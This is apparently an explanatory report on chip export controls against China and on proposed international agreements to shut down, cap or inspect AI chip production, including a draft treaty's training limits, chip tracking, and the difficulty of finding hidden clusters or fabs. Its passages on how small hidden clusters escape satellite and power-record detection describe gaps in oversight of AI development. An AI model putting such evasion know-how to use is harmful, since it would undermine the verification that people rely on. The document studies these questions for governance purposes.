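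The bill would ban sales of immersion scanners to all of China. It would also restrict the plants of five named Chinese companies: SMIC, Huawei, the chipmaker Hua Hong and the memory makers CXMT and YMTC. Allies would have 150 days to adopt matching rules, after which the United States would impose its own rules on their companies.

It would do so through the foreign direct product rule, which lets the US government control foreign goods made with American technology. ASML's machines qualify because they use American components, such as light sources from Cymer in California. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* explains that companies defying the rule could face fines, lose access to American technology or even have assets seized. The United States could therefore stop many Dutch exports without Dutch consent, though doing so would cause serious diplomatic damage.

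Accounts differ on which version of the bill banned servicing. Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-exporting discretion* describes the original bill as covering both sales and servicing. *Lithography War* (2026), by the pseudonymous lithography engineer @lithos_graphein, attributes the servicing ban to the Senate version. Servicing matters because China already has hundreds of machines, which a ban on new sales would not affect.

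The bill had not become law by 5 December 2026. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it on 22 April by 36 votes to 8, and supporters are trying to attach it to the annual defence bill, which Congress passes nearly every year. The House and a Senate committee had each approved a defence bill by mid-October, according to *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026), but the two chambers still have to agree on a final text. *Dutch PM to Press Trump on MATCH Act* (Faisal, 2026) reports that negotiators hope to finish by 20 December.

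The Dutch government is trying to prevent that. Prime Minister Rob Jetten has called the bill "extremely unwise" and plans to raise it with Trump at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December. His trade minister told parliament that the Netherlands "will not be dictated to" (Quell, 2026, *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales*). If the bill passes, the Dutch will formally ask Washington not to enforce it. The European Commission, Germany and France are working with them.

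China accounts for about 20 per cent of ASML's sales. JPMorgan estimates that the restrictions could cut the company's 2028 revenue by 10 per cent, according to 葉 (2026), in *美國會推 MATCH Act 擴大晶片設備禁令 歐盟艾司摩爾首當其衝*. Under Chinese regulations adopted this year, foreign companies could also face heavy penalties if they break contracts to comply with another country's sanctions, so ASML might have to break Chinese law to obey American law.

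### Would tighter controls speed up China's own machines?

ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, accepts controls on the most advanced technology but opposes cutting China off completely. He thinks a country with no hope of buying machines will put two or three times as much effort into building them. He says ASML has had close to 100 per cent of the Chinese market for almost 30 years (观察者网, *阿斯麦CEO耍心机*, 2026). Selling older machines keeps China dependent on them.

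ASML has a large financial interest in this argument, but that does not make it wrong. Chinese fabs that can buy a reliable Dutch scanner have little reason to risk their production on a domestic one, and without customers, a domestic toolmaker cannot learn from how its machines fail in a working fab.

CNAS answers that China decided more than a decade ago to make its own chips and will stick to that plan whatever ASML sells. Tighter controls would still slow it down, since China has few experienced lithography engineers. Without ASML's help, some of them would have to switch from developing new machines to keeping old ones running.

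Both arguments have some support. China began building EUV machines only after it lost access to ASML's, but it started producing DUV scanners while imports were plentiful. In the first few years after a ban, the loss of 90 machines a year would outweigh the five or so that Chinese companies could make, but after ten years the extra investment might matter more.

ASML's machines need specialised maintenance about every six months, and CNAS expects China's scanners to deteriorate significantly within a year without it. A ban on servicing would therefore work much faster than any ban on new machines, but nobody has tried one on a country's whole stock of scanners.

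@lithos_graphein, who has worked in lithography for 30 years, considers it a disastrous mistake to have ASML stop maintaining immersion scanners in China. China has an estimated 350 of these scanners, worth more than $25 billion, and a Chinese toolmaker could take over their maintenance and study them part by part. The engineer thinks the data the machines produce are even more valuable, because ASML uses the data to improve its designs and does not show them to the fabs. With those data, a Chinese company could learn how to build the scanners that the controls withhold.

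The engineer would rather keep selling China some scanners, arguing that they keep Chinese rivals out of the market. Nikon makes comparable scanners but cannot get them into advanced fabs. Meanwhile, the chips China can make will become obsolete, so Washington does not need to hurry.

The comparison with Nikon is less convincing for China than for other countries because Beijing can order a state-backed fab to use a worse machine, while TSMC can choose the one with the best record. China also already has hundreds of scanners it could take apart, but the slow progress of its EUV prototype suggests that access to the hardware alone is not enough. If the machine data are as useful as the engineer believes, they are the strongest reason to continue servicing.

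Both predictions could come true. Production could fall in the first year as machines broke down, then recover as Chinese engineers learned to repair them. Fabs could also keep their most important scanners running with parts taken from others. If AI chips need only a few dozen of the 350, China could lose most of them and still supply Huawei, though factories making chips for cars and appliances would suffer badly. Some observers expect Washington to license servicing even under the new law, because a collapse in Chinese chip output could raise prices worldwide.

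### Lessons for a worldwide stop

The controls have worked best on the product that is hardest to move and has only one supplier.

| Product | Who supplies it | What China obtained |
|---|---|---|
| EUV machines | ASML | No machine known to be in production |
| DUV immersion scanners | ASML, with about 90 per cent of sales, and Nikon | About 350, mostly bought legally |
| AI chips | A few designers and many resellers | Over 1 million H100-equivalents bought through known channels, perhaps 660,000 smuggled, and others rented abroad |

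A worldwide stop that covered only EUV machines would leave open the route SMIC has taken, so it would also have to cover immersion scanners, which print layers of almost every modern chip, including those in cars and household appliances. Including them makes the target larger and the damage to other industries greater than ASML's EUV monopoly suggests.

A stop would also have to meet a much higher standard than the export controls. The controls have succeeded if China produces 2 per cent as many advanced chips as its rivals, because the United States only wants to stay ahead. But that output could defeat a stop if it was enough to train an AGI.

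The export controls also show the danger of slow negotiations. The Dutch were still closing gaps two years after the United States announced its main equipment controls, and the machines China bought in that time may run for 30 years with proper care.

Export controls on China differ most clearly from a worldwide stop in their effect on companies' revenue. The countries that restrict sales to China want their own companies to produce as much as possible, and those companies can sell to other buyers. ASML had record sales of €11.7 billion in the third quarter of 2026, and its net profit more than doubled from a year earlier. In a worldwide stop, there would be no other buyers. The Dutch government is already fighting a bill that threatens a fifth of ASML's sales, so it would need a far stronger reason to give up the rest.

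To stop AGI development, the United States would also have to change its aim. It can pressure the Dutch government now because it stands to gain from China's loss, but it would then have to apply the same pressure while shutting down its own most valuable industry. The H200 sales show how quickly its priorities can shift even when only China's chips are at stake.

In one respect, a worldwide stop might be easier than the current controls. China is trying to escape those controls because its rivals can still buy what it cannot. If nobody could buy new machines, China would no longer be falling behind, and Fouquet's warning about driving a country to despair would apply less. Beijing could also let inspectors into its fabs in return for inspections elsewhere, something it has no reason to do for countries trying to contain it.

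But the controls may have made such a bargain harder to reach. They have given China's leaders seven years of evidence that Washington uses chip technology to hold their country back, and a proposal to freeze production while the United States has most of the world's AI chips would look like another attempt to do so. China also has more to give up than it did in 2019. In addition to its imported scanners, it now has companies that build scanners, and a stop would have to include them.

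## Proposed agreements to stop, cap or monitor chip production

Export controls bind one country for the benefit of others, but an agreement to stop AGI development would have to bind every country with advanced chip plants or large data centres, including those that write the rules. *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a brief by UN advisers, describes computing hardware as one of the most promising places to check what AI developers are doing, because they cannot work without it.

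Three proposals would use the chokepoints with the consent of the governments that control them. *Systematically dismantle the AI compute supply chain* (Krueger, 2026) proposes closing the advanced chip factories. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah et al., 2025) would cap the number of AI chips the factories make. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) would let production continue under inspection.

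| | Shutdown | Cap | Monitored production |
|---|---|---|---|
| New AI chips | None | A limited number | Allowed, with an optional cap |
| Installed AI chips | Governments buy and remove them | Stay in use, with inspections | Stay in use at monitored sites |
| Chipmaking machines | Shut down | Under export controls | No transfers without American and Chinese consent |
| Largest training run | No figure | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁴ FLOP |

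### Closing the factories

David Krueger, an AI researcher, wrote a post in April 2026 after watching *The AI Doc*, a documentary that presents a choice between locking AI down and letting it develop unchecked. He argues that governments could instead get rid of advanced chips and the factories that build them, because progress in AI now depends on enormous spending on hardware.

In the post, Krueger traces the supply chain from TSMC and its competitors back to ASML, Zeiss and the mines at Spruce Pine in North Carolina. They supply very pure quartz, which the industry needs for the crucibles in which it melts silicon, though Krueger describes the mines as the main source of high-quality silicon.

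The post starts with the most advanced chips and fabs and adds older technology if too much computing power would otherwise remain, but it gives no timetable. Each step back is harder because more companies can make older chips. Governments would compensate the companies they closed and buy back unaccounted-for chips, perhaps at well above the market price. They might have to watch former chip workers to keep the industry from restarting in secret.

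Krueger expects consumers to lose little besides AI, since phones and laptops have hardly improved in recent years. One reader found this hard to assess without knowing whether TSMC would close completely. Continued phone production implies that many fabs would stay open, while closing the mines suggests an end to most chipmaking. If only the leading-edge fabs closed, phone makers could return to an older process, but the older fabs would need spare capacity to fill their orders.

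The best argument for a shutdown is that the race could not resume at once if the agreement later failed, because the fabs, the EUV machines and the equipment for building them would be gone and the teams would have dispersed. If a pause broke down while the chips and fabs still existed, the race would resume immediately. This argument came up in the discussion of the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario published in mid-2026 in which the United States and China agree on a "Plan A" that delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040 but lets them keep adding data centres under supervision. A reader asked why governments with that much political will did not dismantle the supply chain instead.

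One of the scenario's authors thought this might be as good as Plan A or better, but worried about secret projects. A hidden cluster of 100,000 GPUs gives its owner little advantage while rivals have millions, but it could be decisive if everyone else has given theirs up.

The reader replied that governments frightened enough to scrap their own chip industries would not want a secret project, and estimated that spies would have an over 70 per cent chance of finding one. Hidden chips would also break down, with no replacements. Another participant answered that frightened governments would still be tempted to cheat, because each side would gain from having slightly stronger AI than the other.

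If a tenth of the hidden chips failed each year, more than half would still work after six years, so an agreement could not rely on wear alone to disable them.

### Capping output

A cap would keep the factories open but limit what they could sell. According to *How to Catch a GPU*, which compares eight proposals, *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* combines a cap with other measures, including export controls on AI chips and chipmaking equipment, production tracking, on-site inspectors and identity checks on cloud customers. Software in each chip could also require a licence that the owner has to renew.

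The effect of a cap depends on its level. Suppose governments allowed only enough new chips to replace those that fail:

1. The world has roughly 50 million H100-equivalents.
2. If a tenth fail each year, replacing them takes 5 million a year.
3. At the recent growth rate, factories are adding about 48 million a year.
4. The cap would therefore cut output by about nine-tenths.

Broadcom alone would use up the world's allowance in under eight months at its pace in the third quarter of 2026. A cap at this level would cost companies that sell mainly AI chips almost as much as closure.

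The cap would also leave factories able to make nearly ten times as many chips as the agreement allowed. A government that broke the agreement could produce almost a decade's allowance in one year, unless the idle production lines had closed or switched to other products. The cap would have to limit computing power, because if it limited the number of chips, designers would put more computing power into each one.

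Another participant in the discussion of *AI 2040* preferred heavily restricting the supply of computing power rather than expanding it as in Plan A, and guessed that the restrictions could cause a delay of 15 to 30 years even if researchers remained free to improve their methods. As with a full production stop, a delay that long is plausible only if developing better methods depends heavily on large experiments.

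### The draft treaty's limits on training

The draft by Scher and colleagues, who work in MIRI's technical governance team, is the most detailed of the three proposals. It aims to prevent superintelligence, which it defines as AI capable of planning and carrying out the destruction of humanity. It would halt development earlier, before anyone builds an AGI that could automate AI research.

The United States and China would form an Executive Council, which other countries could join later. All its decisions would need the consent of every member. A technical body would run the inspections and adjust the limits, but either government could veto its actions.

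Article IV sorts training runs by size.

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Developer submits code and data, uses only listed methods and gets written approval from American and Chinese inspectors |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Prohibited, with possible exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars |

A separate limit of 10²³ FLOP applies to further training of existing models. People could keep using those models but couldn't improve them much.

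Developers already train models with more compute than the upper limit would allow. DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and by mid-2025 between 50 and 100 models had exceeded 10²⁴. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training it. They set the compute limit low to allow for better training methods. They cite as a precedent the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, whose limits forced the signatories to scrap dozens of warships.

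### Gathering the installed chips

Article V applies to any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. Within 120 days, each country would have to find all such clusters on its territory and bring them into declared, monitored sites.

The figure of 16 follows from the training limits. Running 8-bit arithmetic at half their full speed, 16 H100s would need a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴. Someone with so few chips could therefore train modest models without supervision but would struggle to break the ban.

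Large data centres could stay in place and remain privately owned. Owners of smaller clusters might have to move their chips to a bigger site and use them over a network, as cloud customers already do. They would have to announce any transfer 14 days ahead. Broken chips would count as working until inspectors certified their destruction, so that nobody could report chips as scrap and secretly repair them.

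The deadline looks unrealistic for small clusters. In an appendix, Scher and colleagues expect countries to register clusters of 10,000 or more H100-equivalents on the first day, but to take until the second year to register clusters with only 16.

Scher and colleagues argue that the danger comes from the absolute number of unmonitored chips, whatever their share of the total. They therefore oppose skipping this search and monitoring only new chips, which some people favor because new chips will soon outnumber the old ones. They also reject voluntary registration, since the United States and China would each assume the other was hiding chips.

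### Production under watch

Under Article VI, inspectors would follow AI chips from the fabrication of logic and memory dies through packaging, testing and assembly to a declared data centre. If they could not track a plant's output, the plant would have to stop making AI chips until they could.

| Product | Transfer between members | Transfer to anyone else |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips | Normally approved, and tracked | Normally refused |
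| Equipment for making AI chips | Only if the whole Executive Council agrees | Normally refused |
| Other advanced chips and equipment | Unrestricted | Only with authorisation |

Scher and colleagues would let chip production continue because AI chips have valuable uses apart from developing new general-purpose AI, and because they think inspectors could keep track of the chips. Current AI chips are easy to tell from phone chips by their high-bandwidth memory and matrix-multiplication circuits. Access to chips would also give countries a reason to join the agreement.

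If monitoring failed or smuggling could not be controlled, the fallback would be a ban on all new AI chips. Even then, inspectors would need access to the fabs to confirm that they were not making AI chips. Such inspections have a precedent in the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, which let American and Soviet inspectors monitor each other's former missile plants for 13 years, weigh departing vehicles and sometimes X-ray them.

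The draft is stricter about equipment than about chips because it assumes that AI chips last only a few years, while a plant can keep making new ones for many. A country could join the agreement, import a complete supply chain and then leave. At the rate Patel estimates, one EUV machine would support nearly six gigawatts of AI chips over 20 years.

Chips would probably last longer in a shortage than Scher and colleagues assume, but a machine that makes replacement chips would still be more dangerous in the long run than any single shipment of them.

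The same lithography machine can print phone processors and AI chips, so members could evade the rule if they were free to import any machine they called equipment for phone chips. The draft leaves the exact list of equipment to an annex, which would have to cover machines with both uses.

An optional cap on annual production would allow modest growth and the replacement of old chips. It is meant to keep any country from gaining enough capacity to try to build superintelligence quickly. Article VIII also bans research into better AI chips and manufacturing methods. The ban would stop designers from getting around a cap, and would make secret data centres harder to run, since more efficient chips need less electricity and cooling.

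### Checking what the chips do

An inspector can know where a chip is without knowing what it is computing, so Article VII requires continuous monitoring at the declared sites, through inspectors, tamper-proof cameras and measurements of power, heat and network traffic. Operators would declare what they had run, and inspectors could rerun some of it to check. If these methods were not good enough for a particular site, its chips would have to be switched off.

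Most of the permitted work would be running existing models. Scher and colleagues suggest using slow network cables to separate this from training, which with 2025 methods needs much faster connections between chips. The distinction may become less reliable because the later part of training increasingly consists of generating text and learning from the results.

Chips that report on their own use would reduce the number of inspectors needed. Scher and colleagues estimate that secure versions are two to five years away. The factories making them would also have to be free of tampering. *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing*, from the University of Oxford, finds that no single technique gives enough protection during manufacture. It recommends several layers of checks by neutral organisations, with the strictest checks for the most important chips.

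A larger problem is that the draft was written for the AI of 2025. Scher and colleagues judged that August that existing models could not obviously speed up the creation of superintelligence, so inspectors needed to worry mainly about training. They warned that if a model could automate much of AI research, an agreement would also have to control how people used it. AI now does a growing share of that research, so inspectors might have to distinguish a model used by a hospital from one used to design its own successor, which is much harder than detecting a large training run.

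### The three tasks of enforcement

*How to Catch a GPU*, by Raymond Koopmanschap and Otto Barten of the Existential Risk Observatory, divides enforcement into preventing the misuse of monitored chips, tracking new chips and finding hidden ones. Unlike Barten's earlier criticism of hardware bans, the paper sets politics aside and considers only what enforcement is technically possible, and whether it would remain possible if a violation took less computing power.

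Inspectors can still prevent misuse because they monitor each chip and can cut a whole site's power as a last resort. Enforcement would cost more as violations required fewer chips, but there is no particular number of chips below which it would fail.

Tracking new chips also remains workable, because so few plants make them and governments can halt production if tracking fails. The paper predicts that the search for hidden chips will fail first, because small data centres look like ordinary buildings, but it does not rank either task above the other.

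The table combines its findings with Scher and colleagues' estimates of how fast clusters of different sizes could reach the treaty's upper limit.

| Cluster, in H100-equivalents | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | What an outsider might notice |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3 hours | Very large power lines and cooling plant |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | Cooling towers beside an unusually small building |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Chillers like those of a hospital or hotel |
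| 100 | 4 months | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning |

In one test, a program that searched satellite images for data centres found all those above 10 megawatts, which is about 10,000 H100-equivalents, but none of the smaller ones. Electricity records are not much better for finding small sites, because a data centre with 100 H100s draws about as much power as a mid-sized business, and there are millions of such businesses.

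*How to Catch a GPU* cannot rule out secret clusters of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents if their owners actively hide them. The 10,000 figure is based on a single open-source analysis, and intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

Someone with 100 chips in a container could therefore break the treaty's ban in four months without any visible sign. Because satellites could not enforce the limit, inspectors would have to depend on sales records, interviews and whistleblowers, to whom the draft offers asylum. One such breach would not be a disaster, since with current methods it would produce nothing more capable than models already available to the public.

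They could also demand to inspect a suspected site within 24 hours. But the whole Executive Council must consent, so as long as the United States and China are its only members, either could block an inspection on its own territory. Refusing would look like an admission, but inspectors still could not enter the site.

Controlling the supply of new chips makes this search easier. If no new chips can reach a secret buyer, investigators only have to find those already hidden when the agreement starts. Without that control, new chips would reach secret buyers faster than investigators could find them. Of the eight proposals in the comparison, *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* is among those that include no measures for finding hidden sites.

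### Could a country hide a fab?

Tracking new chips also depends on knowing about every factory that makes them. *How to Catch a GPU* describes a secret factory for frontier AI chips as infeasible today, because it would be too large and complex, and predicts that this will remain true for the next few years.

If AI needs less computing in future, a smaller and simpler plant might make enough chips to violate an agreement. The paper argues that this plant would still be easier to find than the data centres that could violate the agreement by then. Hidden data centres would therefore cause enforcement to fail before hidden chip plants became the main problem.

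The argument is sound about size, but a secret fab would not need to be as large as a commercial one. Under the earlier assumptions for Chinese production, each wafer yields 16 working AI dies. A line processing 100 wafers a month would make about 19,000 dies a year, enough for 9,600 of Huawei's two-die chips. The line would process only 0.5% as many wafers as a campus making 20,000 a month, but the finished chips could pass the treaty's upper limit within days.

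A small chip production line would still be hard to hide because of its equipment. It would need at least one of every machine in the process, along with skilled engineers and a supply of fast memory. *How to Catch a GPU* recommends tracking chipmaking machines as well as chips, which would make a small line about as hard to equip as a large one.

A declared fab could also make AI chips secretly. A plant that makes car chips, for example, already has a clean room, power and staff, and might run a few AI wafers between ordinary orders. Inspectors would have to check what it made, which is a reason to extend monitoring beyond the handful of plants that make AI chips today.

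### Would the suppliers' governments agree?

Scher and colleagues accept that neither the United States nor China was worried enough in 2025 to stop. They believe that leaders who understood the danger would act, and that the two countries together could bring in most other countries through security guarantees, access to AI and, if necessary, sanctions. They also describe a slower route, beginning with shared information and voluntary declarations, that governments could start before they were ready for a full halt.

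Taiwan is a special problem because China does not recognise it as a state. Scher and colleagues point to nuclear inspections as a precedent. Taiwan is not a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it lets international inspectors into its nuclear facilities under an agreement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency. A similar arrangement could cover its chip fabs.

This design has the advantage that inspections would cost suppliers less than closure. But its ban on research into better chips would end the steady improvement that ASML and TSMC sell, and a strict cap would remove most AI orders. The Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea would bear much of this cost, and at first they would have no seat on the Executive Council. They could reasonably ask for seats and compensation before giving up their most valuable industries.

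The freeze on research would also preserve China's disadvantage in chipmaking, because China would have to stop developing its own EUV machines while ASML's continued to run in Taiwan. In return, China would get a veto over the whole system, and the United States would give up its lead in AI. Whether Beijing would consider that fair is uncertain, particularly after seven years of export controls.

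The American government might be unable to carry out its side of an agreement even if the president wanted to. In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman objects that Plan A treats the country as a single actor. Companies own the data centres, Congress controls legislation and spending, courts rule on property rights, and formal treaties need the Senate's consent.

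The draft treaty partly answers this by citing the US government's power to take private property for public use if it pays compensation, and the laws Congress has passed to carry out earlier agreements on chemical weapons and on gases that damage the ozone layer. Those precedents show that the legal tools exist, but not that there would be enough votes to use them. The payments would also be far larger, since AI companies are now among the most valuable in the world.

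### Joining, building up and leaving

Any country could leave the treaty with 12 months' notice. Under Article XV, it would have to use that time to hand over or permanently disable its large clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips. If it tried to build superintelligence after leaving, the remaining members could act against it, first with sanctions and, as a last resort, with military force.

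A government determined to win a race would be unlikely to surrender its chips first, and it could expel the inspectors and start training the same day. Under the treaty's assumptions about speed, the roughly 1.8 million H100-equivalents that Chinese companies had at the end of 2025 could complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP, a hundred times the limit, in about 16 hours. Google's chips could do it in six hours.

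Scher and colleagues acknowledge that letting chips exist would give others less time to intervene if a country broke the agreement. If governments instead dismantled the chips and the supply chain, that country might need a decade or more to rebuild. But they want to keep the benefits of existing AI, and they think good monitoring and a firm willingness to enforce the rules would be enough.

North Korea is a warning against relying on threats alone. It left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and built nuclear weapons despite sanctions. Scher and colleagues mention stronger options that their draft leaves out:

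- The United States and China could install switches that let each permanently disable the other's chips.
- New chips could need regular approval from several countries to keep working.
- Members could put their main data centres in third countries, which could seize them if the owner left.

The option of regular approvals makes the best use of the chokepoints. Because so few plants produce AI chips, inspectors could make sure that every new chip had the lock. At the recent rate of growth, chips made after the rule took effect would outnumber older ones in less than a year. The United States and China would each have to accept that the other could switch off much of its economy's computing, which might make it hard to win support for the arrangement but also hard to leave it once it was in place.

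### How far inspections would have to reach

Critics of Plan A called its chip rules Orwellian. *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, a post by Scott Alexander on his blog Astral Codex Ten, compares them with American rules for addictive medicines such as Xanax. Drug factories and the businesses they sell to must register and accept inspections. This is a nuisance for doctors and pharmacists, but it has not created a police state. Chip factories would be easier to regulate than Xanax factories because there are fewer of them and they belong to bigger companies.

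The comparison works for hardware as long as dangerous AI needs specialised chips. Plan A estimates that training one frontier model on consumer devices would take 5 to 10 per cent of the world's phones and computers. No government could secretly connect that many. If production of consumer devices were on course to double, the plan calls for redesigning their chips so they cannot train AI, or limiting production through tradable permits. At current growth rates, that point would come in the mid-2030s.

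The comparison is less informative about the people involved. Scher and colleagues would interview AI researchers, monitor where they work and place auditors in some organisations. They argue that the present course carries a greater risk of tyranny, because a handful of people in one company could end up controlling a superintelligence. They may be right, but researchers under observation would still give up more freedom than a pharmacist who fills in forms.

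### When violations need less computing

Better methods would weaken every limit in the treaty. If methods become a times as efficient each year, the time before a given computer can do the work of one k times as powerful is

t = ln k ÷ ln a

A hidden container with 100 H100s can perform 10²⁴ FLOP in four months. Matching the results of a 10²⁶ FLOP training run with that much compute would require methods 100 times as efficient as today's. Most of Anthropic's 2026 models used less than 10²⁶ FLOP.

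| Annual improvement in methods | Years until the container is enough |
|---|---|
| 6-fold | 2.6 |
| 3-fold | 4.2 |
| 1.5-fold | 11.4 |

Scher and colleagues conclude from the threefold figure that ordinary computers would eventually become dangerous if progress continued. The technical body could lower the limits, but it would then have to find ever smaller clusters. The draft therefore also bans research that would make general-purpose AI more capable or much cheaper to train. Control of the fabs could slow such research by limiting large experiments, but it could not stop small ones.

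The ban would be easier to enforce for chipmaking than for AI. Scher and colleagues estimate that the main AI hardware companies employ about a million people, but inspectors could monitor the companies rather than each employee, because a few engineers acting alone could not build a fab. The top AI companies employ only about 5,000 researchers, few enough to monitor, but some of them could continue their work elsewhere with ordinary equipment, as could people who had never worked for those companies.

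People who want a halt disagree about how strict the ban should be. In the discussion of *AI 2040*, a commenter wanted to make it a crime to spread important discoveries about AI, because a published method that ran on modest hardware would make limits on data centres useless. Plan A would instead require companies to publish their research, partly so that nobody could gain a lead through secrecy. Someone replied with a warning that secrecy would also make it harder for the public to judge how dangerous AI was.

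Another participant asked what would happen if American and Chinese officials jointly supervised the research and discovered a very efficient method, since both governments would then know it and each could run it in secret. The commenter conceded this would still be very bad news and said secrecy would mainly gain time. Scher and colleagues likewise say their agreement would fail if a new approach to AI needed far less computing power.
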